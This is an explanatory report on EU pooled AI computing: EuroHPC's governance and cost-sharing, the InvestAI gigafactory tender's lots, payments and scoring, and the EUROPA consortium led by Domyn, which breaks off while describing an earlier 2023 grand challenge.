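# EU compute pooling and national AI champions in France and Germany

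## What is being pooled, and what counts as a frontier developer?

The European Union pools public money to buy computing power for artificial intelligence and shares the machines among researchers and companies across Europe. France and Germany pay into this effort and also pursue their own. France backs the model developer Mistral as its national champion, meaning a company that a government favours with money, contracts or diplomacy as the country's contender in an industry. Germany is building its own data centres and models. These efforts affect how many organisations in Europe can build AI models close to the best in the world and decide for themselves what to do with them.

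People who fear a race want few frontier developers, because each additional one gives the others a reason to release sooner and test less. Those who fear dependence want at least one in Europe, so that foreign companies and governments do not decide which models Europeans can use and on what terms.

### Compute and the H100-equivalent

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using a huge body of text and other data. Most of this arithmetic can run in parallel, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains, so developers use specialised chips that do many calculations at once and are much faster than ordinary processors for this work. In a large training run, each chip handles a slice of the data or of the model, then exchanges results with other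 chips before the next step. The chips therefore need very fast links and usually sit in one data centre or a few closely connected ones.

A rough calculation shows why the chips number in the tens of thousands. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, a single H100 would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4. A cluster of 25,000 would need 19 months, too long to keep up with rivals, and a cluster of 100,000 would need just under five months.

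Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 took two weeks to train that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the same run would take less than two hours on Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. Laboratories also need compute beyond the final training run. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* includes the chips on which developers run experiments and serve their customers.

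Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The H100-equivalent expresses any chip's performance as a number of H100s, so 25,000 chips that are each three times as fast as an H100 count as 75,000. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

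H100-equivalents are usually based on raw operations per second, but a chip's memory and its links to other chips also limit what it can do. For this reason, Epoch AI published a separate index in November 2026 for the work of running models. A total in H100-equivalents also doesn't show where the chips are. Ten sites with 10,000 each add up to 100,000, but nobody can use them as one machine without exceptional connections between the sites.

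### EuroHPC and how it divides costs

The EU buys most of its shared compute through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, a public body in Luxembourg created in 2018. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), its current founding law, keeps it in existence until the end of 2033. Its members are the EU, three industry associations and, as of June 2026, 38 participating states, some of them outside the EU.

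A Governing Board makes the strategic and funding decisions, including what to buy. The European Commission (the EU's executive) and each participating state appoint one representative each, according to EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board*. EuroHPC's own material is less clear on whether the industry associations belong to the board. The slides of EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) list them as part of it, but the 2021 statutes give them no seat, and ETP4HPC, one of the three associations, describes its chair as a permanent observer.

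The Commission holds half of all votes, as a single block. The way the states divide the other half depends on the matter:

- On general administration, every participating state has an equal vote.
- On planning purchases and choosing which site will host a machine, only EU member states vote. A decision needs the Commission plus at least 55% of those states, with at least 65% of their population.
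- On the purchase and operation of a particular machine, the states that pay for it vote in proportion to their contributions, and a decision needs 75% of all votes.

No decision can pass without support from both the Commission and the states. If one country pays the whole national share of a machine, that country and the Commission run it together.

Costs follow a similar pattern. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion, on condition that the participating states at least match it. The EU pays up to a fixed percentage of the cost of each supercomputer. The host country, or a group of countries hosting together, normally pays the rest, but for machines meant for industry, a group of companies does.

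| Type of machine | EU pays at most | Owner | EU's maximum share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (at least 10^18 operations per second) | 50% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC | 50% |
| AI-optimised | 50% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC | 50% |
| Mid-range | 35% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC and the host states | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | 35% of purchase costs | EuroHPC, alone or with companies | 35% |

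The EU gets access time for its money, meaning the right to use a stated amount of a machine's computing power over a stated period. Its share of the time is proportional to its share of the cost. If a high-end machine costs €500 million over its life and the EU pays €250 million, half of the hours go into a common pool for users from the EU and associated countries. The host country allocates the other half as it likes. A EuroHPC machine is therefore both a shared computer and a national one, which matters a good deal for France and Germany because both host large machines.

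Public bodies use the EU's hours for free, and so do small firms for their own innovation. Commercial users pay market prices, and the Council of the European Union's 2021 rules limited them to 20% of the EU's time on each machine. If the EU has a half share of a 25,000-chip machine, that limit is equivalent to 2,500 chips running all year. A company that wanted to train a large commercial model would have to qualify under another category or ask the host country.

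EuroHPC has bought twelve supercomputers so far, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*. The fastest is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany, the first in Europe to reach 10^18 operations per second. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026 and that a French counterpart, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027. The ranking covers conventional scientific supercomputers well but AI companies' private data centres poorly, so fifth place is little indication of how JUPITER compares with other machines for training models.

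### AI Factories and InvestAI

EuroHPC began as a programme for scientific fields such as weather, climate, materials and drug design. The Commission announced in September 2023 that it would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) then created the AI Factory. An AI Factory is a supercomputing site with a machine, or part of one, suited to AI, together with a data centre, training courses and staff who help users run their projects. There are 19 in 16 countries, plus 13 smaller "antennas", and EuroHPC puts the investment at €2.6 billion.

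The 2024 regulation reserved these machines primarily for large, general-purpose models. Within about a year, the European Commission had concluded in its *Proposition de règlement du Conseil modifiant le règlement (UE) 2021/1173* (2025) that they were too small for the best ones. It put the most advanced AI Factories at up to 25,000 advanced chips, which it judged would allow only mid-range models. In the final text of January 2026, the Council of the European Union softened "only" to "mainly" but kept the estimate that the next frontier models would need at least three to four times as many chips as the most powerful AI Factories have. Because compute is growing fivefold a year, this mid-2025 estimate is best read as a minimum for models that other companies have since trained.

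InvestAI is the EU's response to that gap. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced it at a summit in Paris in February 2025, with a target of €200 billion for AI investment. Of that, €20 billion is for AI gigafactories, which are planned data centres of at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, financed mostly with private money. The EU hopes to reach the €200 billion through public and private money combined, and its budget contains no such sum.

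### Money, computing time and decisions

Governments can pool three different things under these programmes, and people often talk as if they were one.

Countries pool money when several treasuries pay for the same machine. They pool computing time when users from several countries draw on the same stock of hours. They pool decisions about which model to build when several parties agree on one team and one training plan instead of each building its own model.

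Two companies can share a computer and remain separate developers. For example, a company in Lyon and one in Munich that sell rival language models might both win time on the same publicly funded computer with 100,000 chips. The Lyon company would use all of it from January to April, and the Munich company from May to August. Each would bring its own data and code and take away the model it trained. In September they would still be competing for the same customers.

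If the governments paying for the computer tell the two companies to form a joint laboratory and train one model together, Europe has one developer, even though the building, the chips and the cost are unchanged.

If the shared computer has room for only one large training run this year, a committee has to choose between a company in Lyon and one in Munich. The companies have not merged, but if the one in Munich is rejected and has no other way to train its model, the committee has also decided which model Europe gets. How often this happens depends on how scarce computing time is and whether a rejected applicant can rent chips elsewhere.

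EuroHPC pools money for all its machines, but pools computing time on only part of each. It mostly leaves the choice of model to users, who apply with their own projects. The Council of the European Union required every host site to protect trade secrets. Without that protection, rivals could hardly use the same machine. The 2026 regulation moves somewhat towards shared decisions. It mentions EU and national initiatives to develop joint AI models, and it permits free access time for "open-frontier" models that EuroHPC picks in a Europe-wide competition. A competition with one winner would closely resemble the awkward case above.

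### Counting independent frontier entrants

An independent frontier entrant is an organisation that trains near-frontier models from scratch and decides for itself what to train and release. Whether an organisation qualifies depends on the answers to four questions.

One test of a frontier developer is whether it trains its own models from scratch. Many companies instead take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and adjust it for a language or an industry. This costs a small fraction of a full training run and can produce very good products, but the company can only move to a newer base model if somebody else publishes one.

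One test of a frontier developer is whether it makes frontier models, meaning general-purpose models close in ability to the best that exist at the time. This standard rises as the best models improve. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that matches them once and then repeats a training run of the same size will be using a fifth of their compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Compute is only evidence of whether a model is near the frontier, because the test is how well the model performs, and better methods can make up for some of the difference in compute. There is no agreed cut-off for "close", so some cases will be matters of judgement.

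One test of a frontier developer is whether it could continue if another government or partner withdrew. A laboratory can lose compute that it uses but does not own, for example if it rents all its chips from one supplier or depends on a grant from two governments. The test is more useful if it separates laboratories whose training would end after losing any one backer from those whose training would only be delayed while they found a replacement. A stricter test would disqualify every AI developer, because none makes everything it needs, and even the JUPITER supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips.

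An independent developer decides for itself what to release. Public support can come with conditions on that choice. Under the 2026 rules, developers that receive free computing time for open-frontier models must make those models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. It still seems fair to call a company that accepts this condition independent if it could have refused and if it controls the rest of its models. A company is not independent if a government or a consortium partner can block any of its releases.

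Laboratories that share a computer all depend on the same funders, so sharing one mainly affects whether a laboratory could survive a funder's withdrawal. A shared laboratory changes who decides on release, and it replaces developers who might each have passed on their own.

Attempts and successes need separate counts because one can fall while the other rises. An organisation makes an attempt when it sets out to train its own general-purpose model at the frontier, and it succeeds when it meets all four tests. If five companies get computing time and one comes close to the best models, that is five attempts and one success. A merger of four struggling laboratories would reduce the number of attempts by three but might produce the only success.

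## What does the EU buy when it supports an AI gigafactory?

When the EU supports an AI gigafactory, it buys computing time. A group of companies raises the money for the site, owns the chips and runs them. The EU promises to be a customer for five years, and the host country (sometimes with others) promises to spend at least as much. They pay only once the machine works, and they get no share of it.

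### How an investment fund became a purchase

InvestAI started as a plan for public investors to own part of the sites. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), a €20 billion fund would use a mix of grants and equity to finance four gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. Investors would take on different amounts of risk, and EU money would reduce the risk for the others. Von der Leyen compared the scheme to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments fund and use together.

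The Commission then asked companies whether they wanted to build such sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis from a European think tank, quotes von der Leyen calling the response "overwhelming" in September 2025. The planned number of sites was up to five by December 2025, according to UKTIN's *European Council adopts position on the updated regulation to create AI gigafactories*, and had grown to seven by July 2026. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* links the increase to strong interest in the 2025 round.

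Regulation 2026/150, which the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, gave EuroHPC two ways to support a gigafactory:

- It could pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment upfront and own the corresponding part for at least five years.
- It could promise to buy access time worth up to the same amount.

In both cases, one or more participating states have to provide a matching contribution, meaning national money that at least equals the EU's payment.

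EuroHPC JU at first intended to let bidders choose between the two models, and wrote in answers to pre-tender questions that it would treat them equally. But the tender it opened on 30 July 2026 offers only the purchase model.

Ignoring the national contribution, suppose a consortium needs €1 billion for computing equipment. With an upfront payment, the EU provides €170 million and the consortium raises the other €830 million. The EU has then already paid, even if the chips arrive a year late. With a purchase, the consortium has to raise the whole €1 billion and receives €34 million a year for five years once the site is running, so the EU pays nothing if the site never opens.

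The purchase is therefore safer for the EU and worth less to the builder. If the consortium's cost of capital is 10% a year and the site takes 18 months to open, the five payments are worth about €112 million on the day the consortium signs, a third less than the upfront €170 million. EuroHPC promised in earlier answers to adjust the purchase for the cost of capital, but the tender sets the ceiling at 17% of the equipment's cost, with no such adjustment. The purchase still helps the consortium borrow, because a signed contract shows banks part of its future revenue.

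The EU also gives up the equipment's remaining value at the end. Under the upfront model, if the consortium took over EuroHPC's part of the machine, the EU would receive that value as extra access time. I don't put much weight on this, because five-year-old AI chips are usually far behind new ones.

Some of the original fund remains. Bidders can include support from an "InvestAI Facility" and the European Investment Bank Group in their financial plans, but this counts towards the money they have to find themselves. The €20 billion figure also remains, but EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) uses it for the private investment that public purchases should help to attract.

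### Two sizes of gigafactory

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the seven sites into two lots and each site into two phases. They give all sizes as minimums, in H100-equivalents, and all payments as maximums.

| | Lot 1 (four sites) | Lot 2 (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Size in first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Size in second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
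| EU payment per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| EU payment for the whole lot, first phase | €400 million | €600 million |
| EU payment for the whole lot, second phase | €1.6 billion | €2.4 billion |

The EU's payments total €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Matching contributions bring the public total to at least €10 billion, and the hoped-for €20 billion of private money would bring the overall total to the €30 billion that politicians usually quote.

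Only the first phase of funding is firm. At the launch, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU had committed only about €1 billion. If states match that, firm public money comes to €2 billion, or about 7% of the €30 billion headline figure. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating. It also depends on creating a successor to EuroHPC and on a separate decision to release the money.

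The first-phase sites are not yet gigafactories by the EU's own definition. EuroHPC puts JUPITER, its largest existing machine, at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A first-phase site in Lot 1 is roughly the same size, and one in Lot 2 is about 1.7 times as large. Bidders must submit a binding plan for reaching full size, but their 12 months to carry it out start only when the EU has the money for the second phase. If the next EU budget provides too little for that phase, some sites could stay at their first-phase size unless private customers pay for the expansion.

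The number of physical chips will be much smaller than the figures in the table. EuroHPC counts one Nvidia GB300 in a rack of 72 as 4.55 H100s, and one next-generation Vera Rubin as 7.26. A full Lot 2 site therefore needs about 22,000 GB300s or 14,000 Vera Rubins, and a first-phase Lot 1 site needs as few as 3,500 Vera Rubins.

EuroHPC calculates these scores from manufacturers' specifications. Chips can store numbers in formats of different lengths, and shorter formats are faster but less precise. For each format, the score is 1 / (1/C + 1/M), where C is the chip's calculation speed and M is an estimate of the speed that its memory can sustain. Slow memory therefore limits a chip's score even if its arithmetic is fast. EuroHPC then takes a weighted average across formats and divides it by the H100's result.

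The 4-bit formats make up 22.5% of the weight, and the H100 scores zero on them because it doesn't support them. Developers have mostly used 4-bit numbers to run models, and 8-bit or 16-bit numbers to train them. The conversion therefore probably overstates how much training a new chip can do compared with an H100.

A consortium can also spread a gigafactory across several sites. One site must have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, but a Lot 2 project can reach 100,000 by adding smaller sites, including in another country. If the sites are in different countries, the EU divides its payment between those countries. When only one site is full-scale, it does so in proportion to the chips in each country. Spreading the chips makes it easier for several governments to share a project, but a developer that wants to train one model on 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to split the work across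 the sites.

### What 17% buys

The 17% limit applies to the cost of computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networking, racks, their cooling and the basic software. The consortium pays for the building, the site's general utilities and all running costs. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory needs a total investment of at least €4–5 billion, so one with €4 billion of computing equipment alone would be fairly large.

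Seventeen percent of €4 billion in computing equipment is €680 million. A Lot 2 site could receive all of it, because its ceiling is €1 billion over both phases. A Lot 1 site could receive only €500 million, its ceiling, which is 12.5% of the €4 billion. To receive the full €1 billion, a Lot 2 consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment. EuroHPC applies the limits to each phase separately, so the exact figures depend on when the consortium spends the money.

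With a matching contribution, public buyers would spend €1.36 billion at the Lot 2 site, equal to 34% of the equipment's cost. They would probably get much less than 34% of the computing time, because the price of an hour has to cover electricity, staff, support, interest and profit as well as the chips.

At an illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, €1.36 billion buys 680 million hours, enough to run about 15,500 H100-equivalents continuously for five years. That is 16% of a site with 100,000. The price would have to be about €0.91 for the public share to reach 34%. Newer chips should make an H100-equivalent hour cheaper by the time the sites open, but bids are confidential, so the real prices are unknown.

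At the same illustrative price, the €2 billion in firm money, spread over five years, would pay for about 23,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, in total across all seven sites. That is close to the size of JUPITER. At €1 an hour, it would pay for about twice as many.

EuroHPC will update prices for the second phase with a formula that keeps a fifth of the original price fixed and adjusts the rest for inflation and the market price of renting AI chips. If market prices halve and there is no inflation, the public price falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of its original level. If the EU started at the market price, it would then be paying 20% above it. The formula protects operators from part of a price collapse, at the expense of public buyers.

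### Which services, and for whom

EuroHPC is buying more than raw chip-hours. It divides services into three layers:

- **Layer 1** is managed access to the hardware. It suits expert teams that bring their own software, including developers that train large models.
- **Layer 2** adds ready-made programming environments and tools for tracking experiments, so that users can build or adjust models without managing the machines.
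- **Layer 3** consists of finished AI services, such as models that the operator has already installed, translation or document analysis. EuroHPC intends it mainly for public administrations and small firms.

In the first contract, Lot 1 sites must split the public computing time equally between Layer 3 and the two lower layers. In Lot 2, Layer 3 gets 40% and the lower layers get 60%. EuroHPC can shift this split by up to 10% at the start and change it in later contracts. It can also take any amount of the lower layers' share as Layer 1 time, but it pays the Layer 2 price for it.

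Much of the first purchase will thus go towards using already-trained models. That doesn't directly add an independent developer, but it could help one survive. If an operator offers a European company's model to ministries and hospitals, the company may gain customers it would otherwise have struggled to reach.

Public bodies and small firms get the EU's hours for free, as they do on EuroHPC's supercomputers. Companies also get free hours for EU-funded research projects. "Scale-ups", meaning start-ups that have grown past the small-firm stage, get them for their own innovation. Including scale-ups helps model developers, which tend to outgrow the small-firm category quickly. Each state decides how to use the hours it buys. States that don't host a gigafactory can also buy time at the winning sites on the terms of the joint procurement.

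### European control and American customers

Every consortium needs a coordinator to lead the project and sign the contracts. The coordinator must be an EU company controlled by EU companies or citizens. EuroHPC defines control broadly, so a foreign minority investor with veto rights or decisive financial influence could disqualify the coordinator. The sites must be in the EU, and staff of the coordinator or the host company must carry out critical operations there. The consortium can't subcontract core technical work to companies established outside the EU.

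Other members of the consortium face looser rules and can come from a long list of countries that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates. Bidders must plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional, and the first machines will almost certainly use American-designed chips.

A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that pay for the site, oversees each gigafactory. The consortium needs the body's approval to change the site's owner or strategic purpose, or to give access to foreign customers that might threaten the EU's interests. The body has no general power to decide which models users train, so governments are pooling money and computing time but leaving decisions about models to the developers.

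The most disputed rule concerns anchor customers, large customers whose early commitments make the site easier to finance. EuroHPC explicitly allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to take this role, and most of them are American. They can run their part of the site independently, and the conditions on data and jurisdiction that protect the rest of the facility may not apply to their services. They must still screen their users.

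For example, an American cloud company could rent half of the 100,000 H100-equivalents in a European-controlled building and resell that capacity through its own cloud service.

Open Future argues that this undermines the purpose of the programme, because the customers big enough to make the sites viable are likely to be the companies Europe wants to depend on less. It also questions whether European customers will ever need sites of this kind. EuroHPC defends the exemption by arguing that large cloud companies can help a site open early and cover its costs, and requires bidders to show how they will attract more European customers over time.

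Both arguments depend on how much of a site's capacity the anchor customers take and for how long. A one-year contract for capacity that would otherwise sit unused takes very little away from European developers, but a ten-year contract for most of the chips would leave them barely able to use the gigafactory.

### Can a developer get the whole machine?

A large training run needs many chips at once, so the example in section 1, where two companies take turns on one computer, only works if each company can use the whole machine during its turn.

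EuroHPC has included a clause for exceptionally heavy work. When public buyers ask for it, the consortium must provide a single, undivided block of computing, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". The two sides then agree on the details. A best-efforts promise means the consortium must try, but doesn't break the contract if it tries and fails.

For a first-phase Lot 2 site with 40,000 H100-equivalents, for example, the EU and the host state together pay €400 million over five years. At €2 an hour, this buys the continuous use of about 4,600 H100-equivalents, of which 60%, or about 2,700, are for the layers where users can train models. If public buyers used a year's worth of hours on those 2,700 all at once, they would fill the site for 25 days.

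Every other customer would have to stop for those 25 days. An operator that has promised 20,000 chips to a cloud company around the clock can't offer the whole site to anyone, but one that sells most of its time on short contracts could do so with a few months' notice. The clause gives a developer a reason to ask for the whole site, but a developer would be unwise to plan a major training run around it. One with enough money could avoid the problem by signing a commercial contract for a fixed block, as an ordinary customer.

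### How EuroHPC chooses the winners

Independent experts assess the bids, and EuroHPC's Governing Board makes the final choice. The overall score is:

0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price

The quality score consists of technical merit (40%), financial feasibility (40%) and impact (20%). The bid with the lowest price, adjusted for chip performance, gets full marks for price, and the others get proportionally fewer.

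The formula gives bidders only a modest reason to build bigger. A Lot 2 consortium that plans 200,000 H100-equivalents for its second phase instead of the minimum 100,000 gains 5 points out of 100. It would lose the same 5 points by charging 25% more than the cheapest bidder. It gets no further points above 200,000, and the ceiling on EU money doesn't rise with the size of the site.

The scoring also has no separate criterion for whether an independent European developer will train its models at the site. The experts can consider this under the impact on the European AI ecosystem, but that whole category is worth only 4% of the final score, while financial feasibility is worth 20%. A consortium with a solid contract from an American cloud company could easily beat one that relies on a promising but unprofitable European laboratory.

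EuroHPC can't select a site, however well it scores, unless the host country has committed money to it. If a country can pay for only one gigafactory, its second-best bid loses, even if it scores higher than winning bids in other countries. The section on French and German projects also covers the state aid rules and the competition between consortia.

### The timetable and the Dublin summit

The wait for national funding commitments has already delayed the programme. EuroHPC had planned to open the tender in February 2026 but opened it at the end of July, with an original deadline of 12 November. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bidding for Lot 2 closed on 3 December 2026, and bidding for Lot 1 closes on 4 February 2027. EuroHPC extended Lot 1 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures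 and submit their financial commitments, which the January regulation had required them to do before the tender opened.

At the launch, EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027. This still looks possible for Lot 2, but Lot 1 will probably take longer. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to open their first phase. A consortium that signs in June 2027 would have until December 2028 and receive public payments until late 2033. Money for the second phase can't arrive before 2028, and each site then has up to a year to expand, so full-size gigafactories are unlikely before 2029.

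EU leaders discussed the programme in Dublin on 13 November 2026, at their first in-depth meeting on AI. Von der Leyen repeated the plan for seven sites and about €30 billion, according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. She also said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider technological sovereignty, and promised a financing proposal at the leaders' next meeting. *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), a report by the Austrian outlet trend, lists more computing power and Europe's own top models among the uses for the money, which would come from private investors and the next EU budget. The EU's planned €5 billion for gigafactories is 1% of the €500 billion.

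*EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the gigafactory plan as stalling. That seems fair for Lot 1, where governments were still looking for their share, but too strong for Lot 2, which kept its December deadline. The larger uncertainty is the second phase. European Council president António Costa said in Dublin that the next long-term budget would be decisive for Europe's AI investment, and singled out the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. The EU has promised to buy computing time on seven sites of 25,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, but it has only a plan for the rest until governments agree on that budget.

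## Which model developers has the EU's shared computing supported?

The EU's shared computing has mostly supported small and mid-sized models so far, many of them designed for European languages. No gigafactory exists yet, so their developers have used EuroHPC's supercomputers. One project, EUROPA, aims to build a frontier model. The Italian company Domyn is building the open-weight model with Fraunhofer, a German network of research institutes.

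### How developers get computing time

Applicants request computing time in GPU hours, each of which is the use of one AI chip for an hour. The amount of computation in a GPU hour varies because some EuroHPC machines are much older than others. Leonardo, in Bologna, has Nvidia A100 chips, which are about a third as fast as H100s at the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training.

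Companies can choose between three routes, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* list as open all year. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives the size of the grants and how long EuroHPC takes to decide:

| Route | Intended for | GPU hours | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Newcomers and small firms | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
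| Fast Lane | Small firms that know supercomputers | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

A company running 1,024 chips at once would use up a Playground grant in five hours, the largest Fast Lane grant in two days, and the largest Large Scale grant in 98 days.

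EuroHPC handles applications for the two smaller routes in the order they arrive. For Large Scale, reviewers assess applications after each of two monthly cut-off dates, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, so a company should have an answer within about a month. That is quick for a public grant, but it excludes the time spent preparing an application and waiting in the machine's queue.

Universities, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects have a separate AI route, which offers 20,000 to 90,000 node hours over six months. Applicants get a decision a month after the cut-off date. A node is a server with several chips. Each of Leonardo's nodes has four GPUs, so the maximum there is 360,000 GPU hours. The biggest scientific projects can apply for "Extreme Scale" access, which has two cut-off dates a year and a six-month review. A team that just misses a date could wait a year for a decision,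 and by then the leading companies may be using five times as much compute.

Applicants for the EU's computing time on its oldest machines can come from EU countries, other participating states and countries that took part in the EU's 2014–2020 research programme. Eligible countries include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Israel.

In return, users generally have to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help with publicity events and submit a final report. Individual calls can add conditions, but these general duties don't include publishing the model, so developers who use the ordinary access routes keep control of what they train.

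### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

A developer that needs more than 2.4 million GPU hours has to win a special grant called strategic access. The European Commission offered one of the largest through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition it opened on 13 February 2026. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the Commission promised a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. In exchange, the winner has to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters and make it widely available in Europe.

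A private company had to lead each bid for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and the industrial partners had to be established in the EU and under EU control, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), an announcement from CINECA, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo. Applicants also needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all 24 official EU languages. They had to agree to make the model open-weight and publish its architecture.

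The requirement for experience with large models probably excluded most European companies that might have been interested. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* encouraged small firms to take part, but very few small firms anywhere have built a model of that size. Mistral would probably have met the requirement.

On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) names Domyn as the consortium's leader but doesn't name the losing bidders or say how many there were, so it is unclear whether the Commission turned down another serious attempt to build a frontier model or had almost no other bidders to choose from. A losing company could still apply for a Large Scale grant or rent chips commercially.

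Two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS, are Domyn's partners. Fraunhofer also takes part in Soofi, a German project to build an open model. None of the partners named so far is French. *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, a Reuters report by Marchandon, mentions Mistral only as another company in the same field. France still contributes indirectly by helping to pay for EuroHPC.

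### How much computing time EUROPA gets

The Commission and Domyn both give the size of the prize only as a percentage. Domyn (2026) calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made, which seems right.

If EuroHPC's whole network has 40,000 H100-equivalents, including about 24,000 in JUPITER, the prize would be 1,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or about 8.8 million hours. At section 2's illustrative price of €2 an hour, that is worth about €18 million. The true figure could easily be half or double this, depending on which machines the Commission counts and how it treats those with few AI chips.

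Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, thinks EuroHPC already gives Europe what it needs. He told Reuters that training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. He has a point about serving, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so Domyn doesn't need a giant data centre for its users. But training alone is still a problem. By the estimate in section 1, 1,000 H100s would take about 40 years to repeat Grok 4's training. The Commission itself had judged EuroHPC's AI Factories too small for the best models, and EUROPA gets only a small part of the network.

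Meeting the threshold of 400 billion parameters won't by itself make EUROPA a frontier model. The Commission encouraged a "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Training a model that has 500 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time takes roughly a twelfth of the computing needed to train one that uses all 500 billion on the same text. Domyn could therefore meet the size requirement without a frontier-sized training run. The competition's other goal, to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks, is much harder to meet.

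### Domyn's record and progress

Domyn started in Milan in 2016 as iGenius and sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. Its backers include the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, the Dutch bank Rabobank and the American bank BNY. According to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, it already had two models with more than 100 billion parameters: Colosseum, with 355 billion, and Domyn Large, with 263 billion.

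Domyn built Colosseum without EuroHPC. Nvidia's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* describes using more than 3,000 H100 chips in Nvidia's cloud for two months. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 4.4 million GPU hours, or half the estimate for EUROPA's prize. But the work was continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text. Domyn says this second stage used 2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, after an original 11 trillion. Colosseum is therefore good evidence that Domyn can handle thousands of chips, but weaker evidence that it can create a very large model from scratch.

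Its clearest experience of training from scratch is with a much smaller model. In May 2026 the company released Domyn Small, a 10-billion-parameter model that builds on one it trained from scratch in 2024. It did this work on Leonardo, in a collaboration with CINECA that began in 2024 (Domyn, 2026). Some of the computing time may have come from the national share of the machine.

EUROPA will be about 50 times as large. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), an October report from Taiwan, gave its planned size as about 500 billion parameters and its release date as 2027. In June, Sharka had promised a release within a year and said that Domyn would train the model from scratch. On 20 October the company released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it had trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. This shows that the team is still training and releasing models, but it is little evidence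 of how EUROPA will perform.

Domyn is also planning its own supercomputer, again called Colosseum, with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. Trabucchi reports in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that Domyn claims it will be Europe's largest supercomputer dedicated to AI and able to support models with over a trillion parameters. If Domyn completes it, the company could keep training models after its year on EuroHPC ends, and would then depend less on the EU and more on its American and Emirati partners.

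### The first competition and Tilde

The Commission had spread its support more widely in an earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, launched in November 2023. It was open only to small and medium-sized companies and attracted 94 proposals. In June 2024 four winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on Leonardo and LUMI, EuroHPC's machine in Finland. Under CINECA's rules, each got €250,000 and 2 million hours.

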